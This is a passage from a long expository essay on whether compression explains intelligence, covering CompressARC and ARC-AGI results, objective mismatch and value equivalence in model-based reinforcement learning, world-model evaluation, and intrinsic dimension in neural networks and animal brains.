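2. A small neural network turns z into a probability for each possible colour of each cell, in every grid including the missing one.
3. The program picks the colours at random according to those probabilities.

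To make such a program print the actual puzzle, one has to specify which random numbers it should use. The length of that specification is roughly

(bits to specify z) + (sum of log2(1/p) over the known cells)

where p is the probability that the network gives to a cell's true colour. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of z that the system has learned and a standard bell curve. The missing grid adds nothing, because any colours are allowed there.

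CompressARC starts with random weights and adjusts them and the distribution of z over 2,000 steps to reduce the total. It records the answers it produces along the way and submits the two most frequent, counting early and uncertain answers less.

In one puzzle, light blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on whether it is at the top, bottom, left or right. After 50 steps, CompressARC's answer had the light blue lines in the right places. After 200 steps, it had large blobs of colour that stopped at the lines, and after 350, the side boxes had the right colours but the middle box was still wrong. By the end, only four of the 18 components of z contained information. They included the positions of the lines and a table that matched colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

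The network has only 76,000 parameters and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. It solved 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 easier training puzzles. A more conventional image network that also learned from one puzzle at a time solved three of the evaluation puzzles (0.75%).

### How much of the score comes from compression

In a web post about the work, Liao and Gu write that lossless compression is "sufficient to produce intelligent behavior". CompressARC also relies on a network they designed specifically for these puzzles. Rotating or reflecting a puzzle, swapping its colours or reordering its examples doesn't change how the network treats it. One kind of layer shifts patterns by a cell, and another carries information along a line in any of eight directions. The network also assumes that black is the background and that the answer contains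 no new colours.

Liao and Gu believe that CompressARC's abilities come from specific layers they added to provide them. It can crop a picture, fill in a missing area and join dots with lines. It can't count, rotate or duplicate a shape, tell whether a shape is connected, repeat an operation many times, or simulate an agent that is following a plan. The length of a description always depends on the language, just as it depends on the choice of universal computer in AIXI. Liao and Gu designed their language for these puzzles, using the training set as a guide. CompressARC differs from the conventional network in both this design and its use of compression, so comparing the two systems can't separate the effects of each.

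CompressARC also leaves the network's weights out of the code length. A puzzle with four pairs of 10 × 10 grids takes about 2,700 bits to write out, since each of the 800 cells has one of ten colours. The network's 76,000 weights would take about 1.2 million bits at 16 bits each. Liao and Gu call leaving them out "somewhat reckless" and think compressing the weights too might improve the results.

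In principle, such a network could memorise the puzzle in its weights without adding to the total. The symmetries make this harder, because the network treats all colours and directions alike unless z distinguishes them, and information in z does count. They don't prevent it completely. In one puzzle, a component of z lost most of its information between steps 600 and 1,000 without any change in the answer, and Liao and Gu think the weights had memorised what it contained.

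The experiment is still good evidence that searching for a short description can uncover a rule from two or three examples, with no other data. But it doesn't show that compression is sufficient, because compression worked only within a design that already contained much of what the puzzles require. Liao and Gu's comparison of methods also includes a brute-force search through hand-written rules, which scored 40% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without any learning.

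Other small systems have borrowed parts of the idea. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that trains from scratch on all the puzzles together. An earlier version, presented in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, learned to predict the input grids as well as the outputs, and so compressed the whole puzzle. Vakde thought this made training much cheaper, but wanted more tests to confirm it. According to a draft of the later post, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, he then switched to ordinary supervised training, and the score went up. He also doubled the number of layers and used more varied data, so the effect of the switch isn't clear, but the higher score didn't require compressing the inputs.

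In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, which runs an evolutionary search for the program that best compresses a puzzle, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers. It uses no neural network and needs about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. One of the paper's section headings is "Compression Is Not All You Need", and Case and Danger treat compression as one of three ingredients, alongside search and pattern-matching.

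ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, gave CompressARC third place in its paper awards. First place went to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. The table compares these systems with OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which has the highest score in ARC Prize's results up to 20 November 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set whose puzzles usually combine several rules. The systems did not all take exactly the same test, so small differences in score mean little.

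| System | What it learns from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One puzzle at a time | 20% | about 4% |
| Vakde's transformer | ARC puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| AlexNot | One puzzle at a time, with hand-written pattern-matchers | – | 13.3% |
| GPT-6.2 | Large-scale pre-training | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Small models have improved since then. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, and that the contest's winning entry scored 91.25%. Another high-scoring entry, which used a 176-billion-parameter language model to write and test programs for each puzzle, scored 87.22. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) attributes this score to many complementary choices in design and training, not to any single component.

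*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, concluded that progress on these puzzles was coming from scale and not from compression, and scores since then fit that view. But the contrast is partly misleading, because large language models are compressors too and have compressed an enormous amount of text before they are tested on a puzzle. The table compares compressing one puzzle with compressing much of the internet and then adding post-training.

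The large models may also have seen similar puzzles in training. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour numbering correctly in its reasoning, although the numbering wasn't in the prompt. CompressARC can't have this advantage, so its 20% is a cleaner measure of what a system can work out from a few examples.

### When the better compressor makes worse choices

CompressARC has to find a rule and apply it, but it never has to take an action and then continue from the result. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the benchmark, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover by playing. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% on it with the standard software and 100% with software that carried the model's reasoning over from one move to the next. Both runs used the same model, so its code length for any given text was the same.

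Even with the same software, a model that predicts better can lead to worse decisions. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one of which has a prize behind it. Its model predicts a picture of 101 black or white cells. A hundred of them are background, and the last shows which door has the prize.

Model A has a loss of 0.1 bits on each background cell and 1 bit on the cell that matters, for a total of 11 bits. Model B has a loss of 0.2 bits on each background cell and none on the cell that matters, for a total of 20 bits, so A compresses the picture much better. But a loss of 1 bit means that A gives the true colour a probability of 1/2, so an agent using A picks the right door only half the time, while an agent using B always picks the right one.

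A model with enough capacity could combine A's background with B's information about where the prize is, and would need only 10 bits, fewer than either. The conflict comes from limited capacity or limited data, which make some errors unavoidable. Training to minimise code length then favours the background, because improving it from B's level to A's saves 10 bits, while learning where the prize is saves only one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how agents learn from rewards, gives a similar case in which a small model uses its capacity mainly on background pixels rather than small moving objects.

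Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named and measured this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied agents that learn to predict the next state of a simulated machine and then use the predictions to plan. They trained 1,000 models for cartpole, in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, and 2,400 for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They then compared each model's log-likelihood with the reward its agent earned. Log-likelihood is essentially code length with the sign reversed, so a higher value means better compression.

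Lambert and colleagues found that models with higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, though with a lot of scatter. They found no clear trend on data from the whole range of possible states. A model's errors about states that a competent agent never enters need not reduce reward. They also followed cartpole models during training and found that reward peaked and then fell while the prediction score was still slowly improving.

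In another experiment, they deliberately damaged a good cartpole model. Planning with it initially earned a reward of 176, close to the 179 or more in the expert data. An optimiser then adjusted only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, to minimise the reward, with a large penalty for lowering the likelihood. The reward dropped to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. The original and altered models produced similar plans except at one moment, when a small change in prediction led to a very different outcome.

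This proves that a better likelihood does not guarantee better control. It doesn't show how often training would produce such a model by accident, because the optimiser was set up to find one. The 3,400 ordinary models are better evidence on that, and they suggest that likelihood and control are only loosely related in general, even in tasks this simple. A later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), also found that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of actions.

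### Testing world models in a control loop

Recent world models generate video of what would happen after an action. Researchers can test them by comparing the video with a recording or by asking people how realistic it looks. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) calls this an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, an agent uses the model to choose an action, sees what really happens, and chooses again. Small errors can then build up, because each action affects what the agent has to predict next.

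In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran closed-loop tests on a range of video models. An agent proposes several plans, the model generates a video of each, and the agent carries out the plan whose video looks best for the task. In one of the four tasks, the agent moves around a building to identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle. Over 551 trials, it succeeded 50.3% of the time without a world model and 58.3% with Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Success rose to 62.6% when Wan2.1 was trained further on examples of actions and the views that followed them. With the same kind of training, a model about a ninth of its size reached 61.0%, higher than the original Wan2.1.

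Automatic ratings of how attractive and clear the videos looked poorly predicted the agent's success. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "controllability", or how well the video follows the agent's intended actions, matters more. But they measure it by how closely the predicted view matches the real one, so it is a kind of prediction accuracy. The result is therefore evidence against judging world models by appearance, and it supports the idea that predicting the consequences of actions is useful. When the agent increased the number of futures it imagined with the same model from about 3 to 11 per trial, its success rate rose from 53.4% to 61.0%.

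The gains were much smaller for a robot arm. The best world model raised success from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues think contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of view.

A generated video can also look good even when the robot in it fails completely at its task. For *MiraBench* (2026), people rated 210 videos of robots doing tasks, generated by a world model. They rated the quality of motion as good or excellent in 60.4% of the videos, but gave such ratings for overall coherence in only 20.9%. In some, the robot moved smoothly without ever reaching for its target. *WorldArena* (2026) similarly found that commercial video models had the best visual scores but improved little on measures specific to robots.

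These results mostly concern appearance. Other tests have measured prediction error directly, with more mixed results. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) studied a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. In parts of the workspace with little training data, planning succeeded 80% of the time at the first measurement, about 89% one training epoch later, and 87.5% at the end, although predictions kept improving throughout. The final dip is small enough to be noise, but the extra accuracy brought no visible benefit. Prediction did matter on a larger scale, since the model predicted worse where data were sparse and its plans succeeded about 18 percentage points less often there (with an uncertainty range of 2 to 39).

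One-step accuracy may also be a poor guide to how well a model reaches distant goals. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained models on a navigation task and found that the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst at reaching distant goals. However, the models also differed in how much of the past they took into account, which could explain the result instead. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) reports that varying the actions in the training data improved predictions on three tasks. In all eight comparisons, the effect on actual success was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so there may still have been a small benefit.

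Some world models predict success well. *ProWorld* (2026) describes a model for judging robot policies without running them on a real robot. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, success rates inside the model correlated at 0.95 with real success rates, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other models. Training on failed attempts as well as successful ones made the model less prone to overestimate success. A model trained on few examples of a robot dropping a cup will tend to predict that the robot holds on to it. For a policy with a real success rate of 10%, a line fitted to the results gives an estimate of about 26% without the failures and 19% with them.

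### Keeping only what affects the reward

If a model can't predict everything, one remedy is state abstraction, which treats two situations as the same if the difference between them doesn't matter. The agent can safely merge two states if every action gives the same expected reward in both and the same probability of moving to each merged group of states. In the example with the doors, 101 black or white cells can form 2^101 different pictures. If the background affects neither the reward nor what happens later, the agent needs only two states, one for each door.

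Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, takes this further by dropping the requirement that the model's predictions be true. Planning methods estimate the value of a state, meaning the total future reward the agent can expect from it. They do this by repeatedly applying an update. For a policy π and a current estimate v, the new value of state s is

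the average of r + γv(s′)

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the average covers everything that might happen when the agent follows π. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if it always gives the same result for this update.

Suppose opening a door leads to a red room worth 0 or a blue room worth 10 with equal probability. With no immediate reward or discounting, opening the door is worth 5. A model in which the door always leads to a grey room worth 5 gives exactly the right value, even though there is no grey room. But the model is as bad as possible as a compressor, because it assigns zero probability to what actually happens, which makes the code length infinite.

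The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019. Grimm names it as an example of the principle. MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari video games without a built-in simulator of their rules. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers. A second part uses that list and a possible move to produce a new list and a predicted reward. A third part estimates from each list how good the position is and which moves look promising.

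DeepMind trained MuZero by comparing these predictions of reward, value and moves with the results of actual play, over several steps at a time. The training did not require the numbers to reproduce the board or the screen. MuZero nonetheless played Go, chess and shogi at least as well as AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that knew the rules. Some of that strength came from searching ahead, but the search used a model that had not been trained to predict what the next position would look like.

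### What happens when the goal changes

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that value-equivalent models can ignore parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task. This causes problems when the task changes. If red rooms are now worth 10, blue rooms 0 and grey rooms 2, the door is still worth 5, but the model with the grey room values it at 2. The model doesn't include the possibility that the door leads to a red room, so the agent can't correct the mistake by planning more and has to learn from the environment again. Similarly, an agent rewarded only for shooting aliens in a video game has no reason to track the colour of the sky, and would be unprepared for a goal that depended on it.

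*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that a mismatch between prediction and reward is often tolerable when an agent has a single task, because the model only has to be accurate about situations the agent meets. After a sudden change in the environment, the agent meets different situations, and errors that used to be harmless start to matter.

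The more goals a model has to serve, the more accurate it must be. Suppose one goal gives a value of 1 to the red room and 0 to everywhere else. The correct value of the door is then 1/2, the probability that it leads to the red room. A model that gets such values right for every possible room must get every probability right, so it can no longer invent a grey room. The second theorem by Richens and his colleagues suggests the same conclusion.

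This changes which of the two models of the doors serves an agent better. Suppose the prize depends on a different cell each day, and all 101 cells come up equally often. If a model's probabilities are accurate and it is equally uncertain about every background cell, an average loss of 0.1 bits means that its best guess is right about 98.7% of the time, and a loss of 0.2 bits means 96.9%. Averaged over all 101 goals, an agent using model A, the better compressor, now chooses correctly 98.2% of the time, compared with 96.9% for an agent using model B.

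That calculation depends on every cell being equally likely to matter, which is rarely true. People and animals care much more about food, danger and each other than about the exact pattern of leaves on a tree, but the leaves may take far more bits to describe. Code length therefore tracks success better when an agent's goals are spread more evenly over the things it could predict.

Small experiments can't settle whether compression is linked to general intelligence. Cartpole has one goal and a state of only four numbers, so it is easy to change the model, hold everything else fixed and measure the effect on reward. Such an experiment can show that a model that compresses better doesn't always act better for a particular goal. But general intelligence concerns success over many goals, and a larger model also has more capacity to predict both the background and whatever earns the reward. Testing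 that link would mean giving the same world models hundreds of unrelated goals, including some that nobody had in mind during training, and checking whether the models with shorter code lengths achieved more of them.

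## How many dimensions brains and neural networks use

An agent that can't predict everything has to keep some variables and ignore others. One popular account holds that this selection is the core of intelligence, because a few hidden variables explain most of what matters and a clever system finds them. Measurements of image classifiers and language models give this account some support. But recordings from animals suggest that brains often spread information over more dimensions than a compact code would need, and that animals make more mistakes when the extra dimensions shrink.

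### The evidence for few dimensions

A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions, but nearly all points in that space look like static. If someone photographs a mug on a turntable under a dimmable lamp, only the angle and the brightness change, so the photographs lie on a curved two-dimensional surface. The manifold hypothesis is that natural data lie on or near surfaces (manifolds) with far fewer dimensions than the raw data.

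Because these surfaces curve, principal component analysis (PCA) tends to overestimate their dimension. A common alternative, TwoNN, uses the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 2^−d, which is half the time on a line, a quarter on a sheet, and about one time in a thousand in ten dimensions. TwoNN estimates d as 1 divided by the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the second distance to the first.

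Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied this method to 14 image classifiers. The dimension rose in the early layers, to between 100 and 120 in most of the networks, and then fell. In the last hidden layer, which had between 512 and 4,096 units, it was only about 12 to 25. Networks with a lower dimension in that layer made fewer mistakes on new photographs, with a correlation of 0.94. In an untrained network, the dimension barely changed from layer to layer. In a small network trained on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the dimension grew towards the output.

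The correlation doesn't prove that low dimension made the networks accurate. The networks came from only three families, and the deepest, ResNet-152, had the lowest dimension, while the oldest, AlexNet, had the highest, so other differences between them could explain the correlation. Compressing a network's codes to their estimated dimension can also reduce accuracy. In *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) estimated that one classifier's 512-number codes for images had 19 intrinsic dimensions, and trained a second network to compress the codes into 19 numbers. Accuracy on a test with 100 categories fell from 83.4% to 77.0%, either because the estimate was too low or because the second network compressed the codes imperfectly.

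Researchers have also measured how many dimensions a language model needs to learn a new task. In Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, the weights of the fine-tuned model are

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the list of pre-trained weights, z is a short list of d adjustable numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads those few numbers over all the weights. Training changes only z. The dimension of the task is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. To judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed only 207 numbers. The smaller RoBERTa-Base needed 896. The number generally fell as models got larger, and it also fell in the course of pre-training.

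Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret d as the description length of the task, given the model. Two hundred numbers fit in less than a kilobyte, but the receiver must already have the enormous model. The 90% threshold is also lenient. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, 76.5% counts as success, even on a yes-or-no task where random guessing would score 50%. The finding nonetheless helped motivate LoRA, a widely used method that fine-tunes a large model by training a small number of added weights.

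### Small variances that matter

Suppose an animal eats berries whose brightness has a variance of 100 and whose smell, which signals poison, varies independently with a variance of 1. The first principal component is brightness, which accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the variance. An animal that remembered only this component couldn't tell which berries are poisonous. Rescaling both variables to a variance of 1 doesn't help, because PCA then ranks them equally. To learn which variable matters, the animal needs to know what happens after it eats a berry, which is the information that state abstraction uses.

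Stretching one variable can also distort estimates of intrinsic dimension. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that multiplying one coordinate of a surface by a large enough factor makes the surface's measured dimension one, whatever its true dimension.

Ansuini and colleagues produced a similar effect with brightness. They brightened images of handwritten digits, each by a random amount that was the same for every pixel. This gave the images an extra way to differ, but their measured dimension fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still classified about 98% of new ones correctly, and the measured dimension of its representations rose in the early layers before falling. It didn't rise when the same network was trained on the original digits. The researchers infer that early layers remove irrelevant variation like brightness, which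 makes subtler variation easier to detect.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) proved in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the rise can't be an increase in true intrinsic dimension. The layers of almost all neural networks are Lipschitz maps, which multiply the distance between any two points by at most some fixed factor. Such a map can bend, fold or flatten a sheet, but it can't turn a sheet into a solid block, so the true dimension must stay the same or fall from each layer to the next. For language models, the true dimension is zero, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length and their representations are therefore separate points.

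Schulte and Rügamer looked for what the estimates measure instead. In three language models, the distances to near and more distant neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers. If every point's nearest neighbour is at distance 1 and its second nearest at 1.1, TwoNN gives a dimension of about 10. Adding 1 to both distances raises the estimate to about 20 because their ratio moves closer to 1, although the data vary in no new direction. The estimates also rose and fell with the entropy of the variances along the principal components, which is high when many directions share the variance evenly. Schulte and Rügamer suggest interpreting the earlier results as measurements of this spread of variance across directions.

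For many purposes the spread is the more useful quantity. The berries vary in two dimensions whether the smell has a variance of 1 or a billionth, but in the second case no animal could smell the difference. The earlier findings can therefore stand as findings about measured dimension. Spread along straight directions probably doesn't explain them fully, though, because Ansuini and colleagues found that the number of principal components needed for 90% of the variance followed much the same profile in trained and untrained networks.

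### What an extra dimension makes possible

Expanding a representation can help even when it adds no information. Suppose food appears when either a light or a tone is on, but not when both are (the exclusive-or of the two signals). Let x be 1 if the light is on and 0 if it is off, and define y the same way for the tone. A simple model neuron fires if ax + by exceeds a threshold t, where a and b are weights.

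To signal food correctly, the neuron must fire for the light alone and for the tone alone, so a and b must both exceed t. It must not fire when both are off, so t can't be negative. But then a + b is more than 2t, which is at least t, so the neuron also fires when both are on. No choice of weights, therefore, signals food correctly in all four situations. On a graph, the four situations are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

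Adding the product xy as a third coordinate lifts one corner of the square, so a flat plane can separate the two pairs. The sum x + y − 2xy is 1 when exactly one signal is on and 0 otherwise. The product is redundant for compression, because x and y already determine it, but a simple neuron can't compute the answer from x and y alone.

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in planning and short-term memory, respond to combinations in this way. In 2013, neuroscientists published an analysis of 237 of these neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember them in order. They then had to recognise the sequence in some blocks of trials and reproduce it with eye movements in others. With four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks, there were 24 situations.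 One neuron responded to a particular object when it came first, and responded more strongly in the recognition task.

There are 2^24, or about 17 million, ways to assign a yes or a no to each of the 24 situations. The researchers estimated how many of these assignments a linear decoder could reproduce from the neurons' activity, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimension. The dimension reached its maximum of 24, but only after they added artificial neurons that matched the statistics of the real ones. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one feature of the task gave fewer than eight dimensions.

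In the recall task, which had 12 situations, the dimension was close to 12 when the monkeys answered correctly and significantly lower when they made mistakes. Yet a decoder could identify the two objects equally well either way, so the monkeys' neurons still held the memory when they made mistakes. The difference in dimension remained when the researchers removed the part of each neuron's response that was a simple sum of separate effects, but it was no longer significant when they removed the part that depended on combinations.

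*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a mouse experiment that is closer to the example of the light and the tone. The mice had to combine two cues by exclusive-or to know which way to turn for a reward. In the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, each cell carried on average 86% less information about the combination when the mouse turned the wrong way.

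The prefrontal result is compatible with the low dimensions measured in image classifiers because the two methods measure different things. The linear decoder's count is closer to the number of independent directions in which the activity varies, which can be larger than the intrinsic dimension when the activity lies on a curved surface. A representation can therefore have few intrinsic dimensions and still let simple neurons read out many different combinations.

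### A visual cortex with no obvious cutoff

*High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) starts from a trade-off in how neurons encode information. A population can carry the most information if its neurons respond independently, which spreads their activity over many dimensions. If their responses overlap, the activity has fewer dimensions and carries less information, but noise affects it less. The paper analyses the responses of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice to natural images. The variance along the nth principal component was proportional to 1/n.

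A 1/n decline is slow. With 1,000 components, the first ten would hold 39% of the variance, the next 90 would hold 30%, and the remaining 900 would hold 31%. If the variance fell as 1/n² instead, the first ten would hold 94%. The researchers also proved that if the variance fell any more slowly than about 1/n, the neural code would no longer be smooth, and tiny changes in an image could produce large changes in activity. The mouse's visual cortex seems to use about as many dimensions as it can without becoming this sensitive to tiny changes.

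*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar decline in macaque monkeys, but from only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* uses brain scans of people looking at natural scenes and finds that variance follows a power law across four orders of magnitude of dimensions. These dimensions were largely shared across people, which is good evidence that even those with little variance are more than noise, because random noise would not match between people. These results fit poorly with the theory that the visual system gradually narrows an image down to the few dimensions that drive behaviour.

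The exact shape of the decline is harder to establish. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* notes that estimating this geometry from noisy responses is a major statistical problem, especially when there are more neurons than trials.

### Abstract and flexible at the same time

Using many dimensions can make it harder to generalize. If the brain gave every situation its own unrelated pattern of activity, learning about one situation would not help in any other. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) tested whether monkeys' brains avoid this problem. They called the representation of a variable abstract if a decoder trained to read the variable in some situations could also read it in others. In the example of the light and the tone, one would train a decoder to detect the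 light using only activity recorded while the tone is on, then test it while the tone is off.

A code can pass this test and still allow the exclusive-or. Let the third coordinate be sxy, where s sets the strength of the mixing. While the tone is on, the code is (0, 1, 0) with the light off and (1, 1, s) with the light on. A natural decoder measures position along the line between these two points, with its threshold halfway.

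When the tone is off, the decoder gives a score of 0 with the light off and 1 with it on. With s = 0.5, the threshold is 0.625, so the decoder is right both times. With s = 2, the threshold rises to 2.5, so both scores fall below it and the decoder misses the light. The neuron can read the exclusive-or in both cases, but at s = 0.5 it has to multiply the third coordinate by −4, which also multiplies any noise in that coordinate by four. Moderate mixing therefore allows both generalisation and flexibility, provided the neurons are reliable enough.

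Bernardi and colleagues found this combination in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex and hippocampus, a region important for memory, and in simulated neural networks. Several variables were abstract at once, and a linear decoder could still read out many others. The geometry changed with task events and the monkeys' performance.

Recordings from people give similar results. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) recorded single neurons in the hippocampus and several other regions, and found that abstract codes emerged in the hippocampus. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, by Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), people used a joystick to chase prey in a computer game while avoiding a predator. Individual neurons responded to combinations of the player's gaze direction and the positions of the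 player, prey and predator. Across the population, the codes for these variables were different enough to avoid confusion but similar enough to allow generalisation from one to another.

### The middle layers of language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured the dimension of representations in five language models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave the models tens of thousands of 20-token passages. Each layer represented a passage with 4,096 numbers, but the measured dimension was only in the tens. It peaked in the early to middle layers, usually between layers 6 and 20.

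The peak was much lower when the researchers shuffled the words and absent in untrained models, so it seems to depend on processing meaningful language. Around the peak, the models' representations lost information about surface features such as sentence length but became much more useful for detecting disordered words, incoherent sentences and the sentiment of film reviews. The representations at the peak were also similar across models.

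In this experiment, models that predicted the text better, and so would compress it into a shorter code, tended to have an earlier peak in estimated dimension (rank correlation 0.65) and possibly a higher one (0.46, which could easily be chance). Good compression of text may therefore go along with expansion inside the model. The evidence is thin, since the correlations use 15 combinations of model and text from only five models. Schulte and Rügamer's theorem also implies that the peak can't be a rise in true intrinsic dimension, but it doesn't explain the differences between real and shuffled text, or between trained and untrained models.

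Layers with a higher measured dimension also predict brain activity better. Cheng and Antonello (2024) found this for brain scans of people taking in language, in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* reports a similar pattern for vision, strongest in high-level visual areas and absent in the primary visual cortex of monkeys. These results may exaggerate the resemblance to brains, because a statistical model can fit a brain's responses more easily using a layer with more dimensions, even if the brain represents things differently.

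### Do models compress concepts harder than people?

People know that robins and penguins are both birds, and that robins are more typical. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (*From Tokens to Thoughts*, 2025) used data from psychology experiments in the 1970s to test whether language models represent both kinds of fact. The data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, with people's ratings of how typical each item was. They compared this data with the internal representations of more than 40 models.

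The models' representations grouped the items roughly as people do. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models usually scored about 0.55 in their best layer. They matched people less closely on how typical an item is of its category. The researchers compared people's typicality ratings with the similarity between each model's representations of the item and the category, such as "robin" and "bird". For most models the correlation was below 0.2, though BERT, a small older model that reads text in both directions, reached 0.38. The layers that best separated the categories generally matched the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

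Shani and colleagues also scored each way of grouping the items on its efficiency. The score adds two quantities, and lower is better:

- The number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. Dividing eight items into two groups of four gives one bit, because it narrows eight possibilities to four.
- The average squared distance between each item and the centre of its group, which measures how much detail the grouping loses.

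The models' groupings always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts because such concepts are more useful for flexible reasoning.

The comparison is unfair to people, however. The researchers made the models' groupings with k-means, an algorithm that works by reducing the second quantity in the score, and they measured all the distances in the models' own representations. The human categories might well score better in a space built from people's own judgements of similarity.

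The typicality result avoids this problem and is better evidence that the models' representations lose distinctions that people keep. But a model could give sensible answers about typical birds without storing typicality as the similarity between two word representations. It is also unclear whether efficiency makes a model more capable, because the efficiency score's correlations with MMLU scores had opposite signs. The ordinary correlation was −0.20 and the rank correlation was 0.51.

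### Generalising, discriminating and cause

Low dimensionality seems mainly to help with generalising, and high dimensionality with telling situations apart. The last layers of an image classifier only have to identify the category. Ten yes-or-no dimensions are enough to label 1,024 categories, so a final layer with many more would mostly be preserving differences between photographs of the same thing. A brain region that informs many different decisions can't discard as much, because a distinction irrelevant to one decision may be essential to another.

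A brain can also move from a detailed representation to one with few dimensions within a single decision. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, primates judged whether two numbers were the same. Their prefrontal neurons first represented the numbers in detail, along with their order. The neurons then represented the decision in a few dimensions that did not depend on the particular numbers, and the same code worked for new pairs of numbers. The number of dimensions a system uses is therefore a poor measure of its intelligence.

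Most of this evidence is correlational, so it can't prove that the number of dimensions causes success. Distraction, for example, might separately cause a monkey's mistakes and disorganise its neural activity. The monkeys' intact memory of the objects makes simple distraction unlikely, but a lapse in some later stage of thought could still produce both effects. The exclusive-or example does prove that a simple linear neuron needs the extra dimension, but real neurons may not need it if they can combine their inputs in more complicated ways.

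Recordings can also reveal information that the animal never uses. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* analyses 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in the visual cortex of each of five mice. The mice watched striped patterns tilted slightly more or less than 45 degrees. The information for telling the two tilts apart kept growing as the researchers included more neurons. Because the mice only watched the patterns, the result shows how much information the recordings contain, and the mice may use much less of it.

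A stronger test would change the dimensionality while leaving the information intact, and check whether behaviour changed. This is hard in a brain but practical in an artificial network. Cheng and colleagues propose limiting the dimension of particular layers while a language model processes text. If limiting the middle layers impaired the model's handling of grammar and meaning more than limiting other layers equally, that would be much better evidence that the expansion is useful.

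## What search adds to a compressor

A system still has to turn what it knows into answers, however it represents that knowledge. One way is to generate candidates and keep one that works, which requires a verifier such as a proof checker or a test suite. Better compression shortens this search, and a simple rule relates the amount of compression to the length of the search.

### How many tries a bit is worth

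Suppose a model assigns the correct answer to a problem a code length of L bits, which means a probability of 2^−L. If we sample answers until a verifier accepts one, we will need about 2^L tries on average. A model that shortens the code by one bit therefore needs half as many tries, so more search can make up for worse compression.

For example, suppose the answer is a program of 20 symbols. A model that encodes it at 2 bits per symbol uses 40 bits, so finding the program takes about 10^12 tries, or 35 years at a thousand tries per second. At 1 bit per symbol, the program is 20 bits long and the search takes about a million tries, or 17 minutes.

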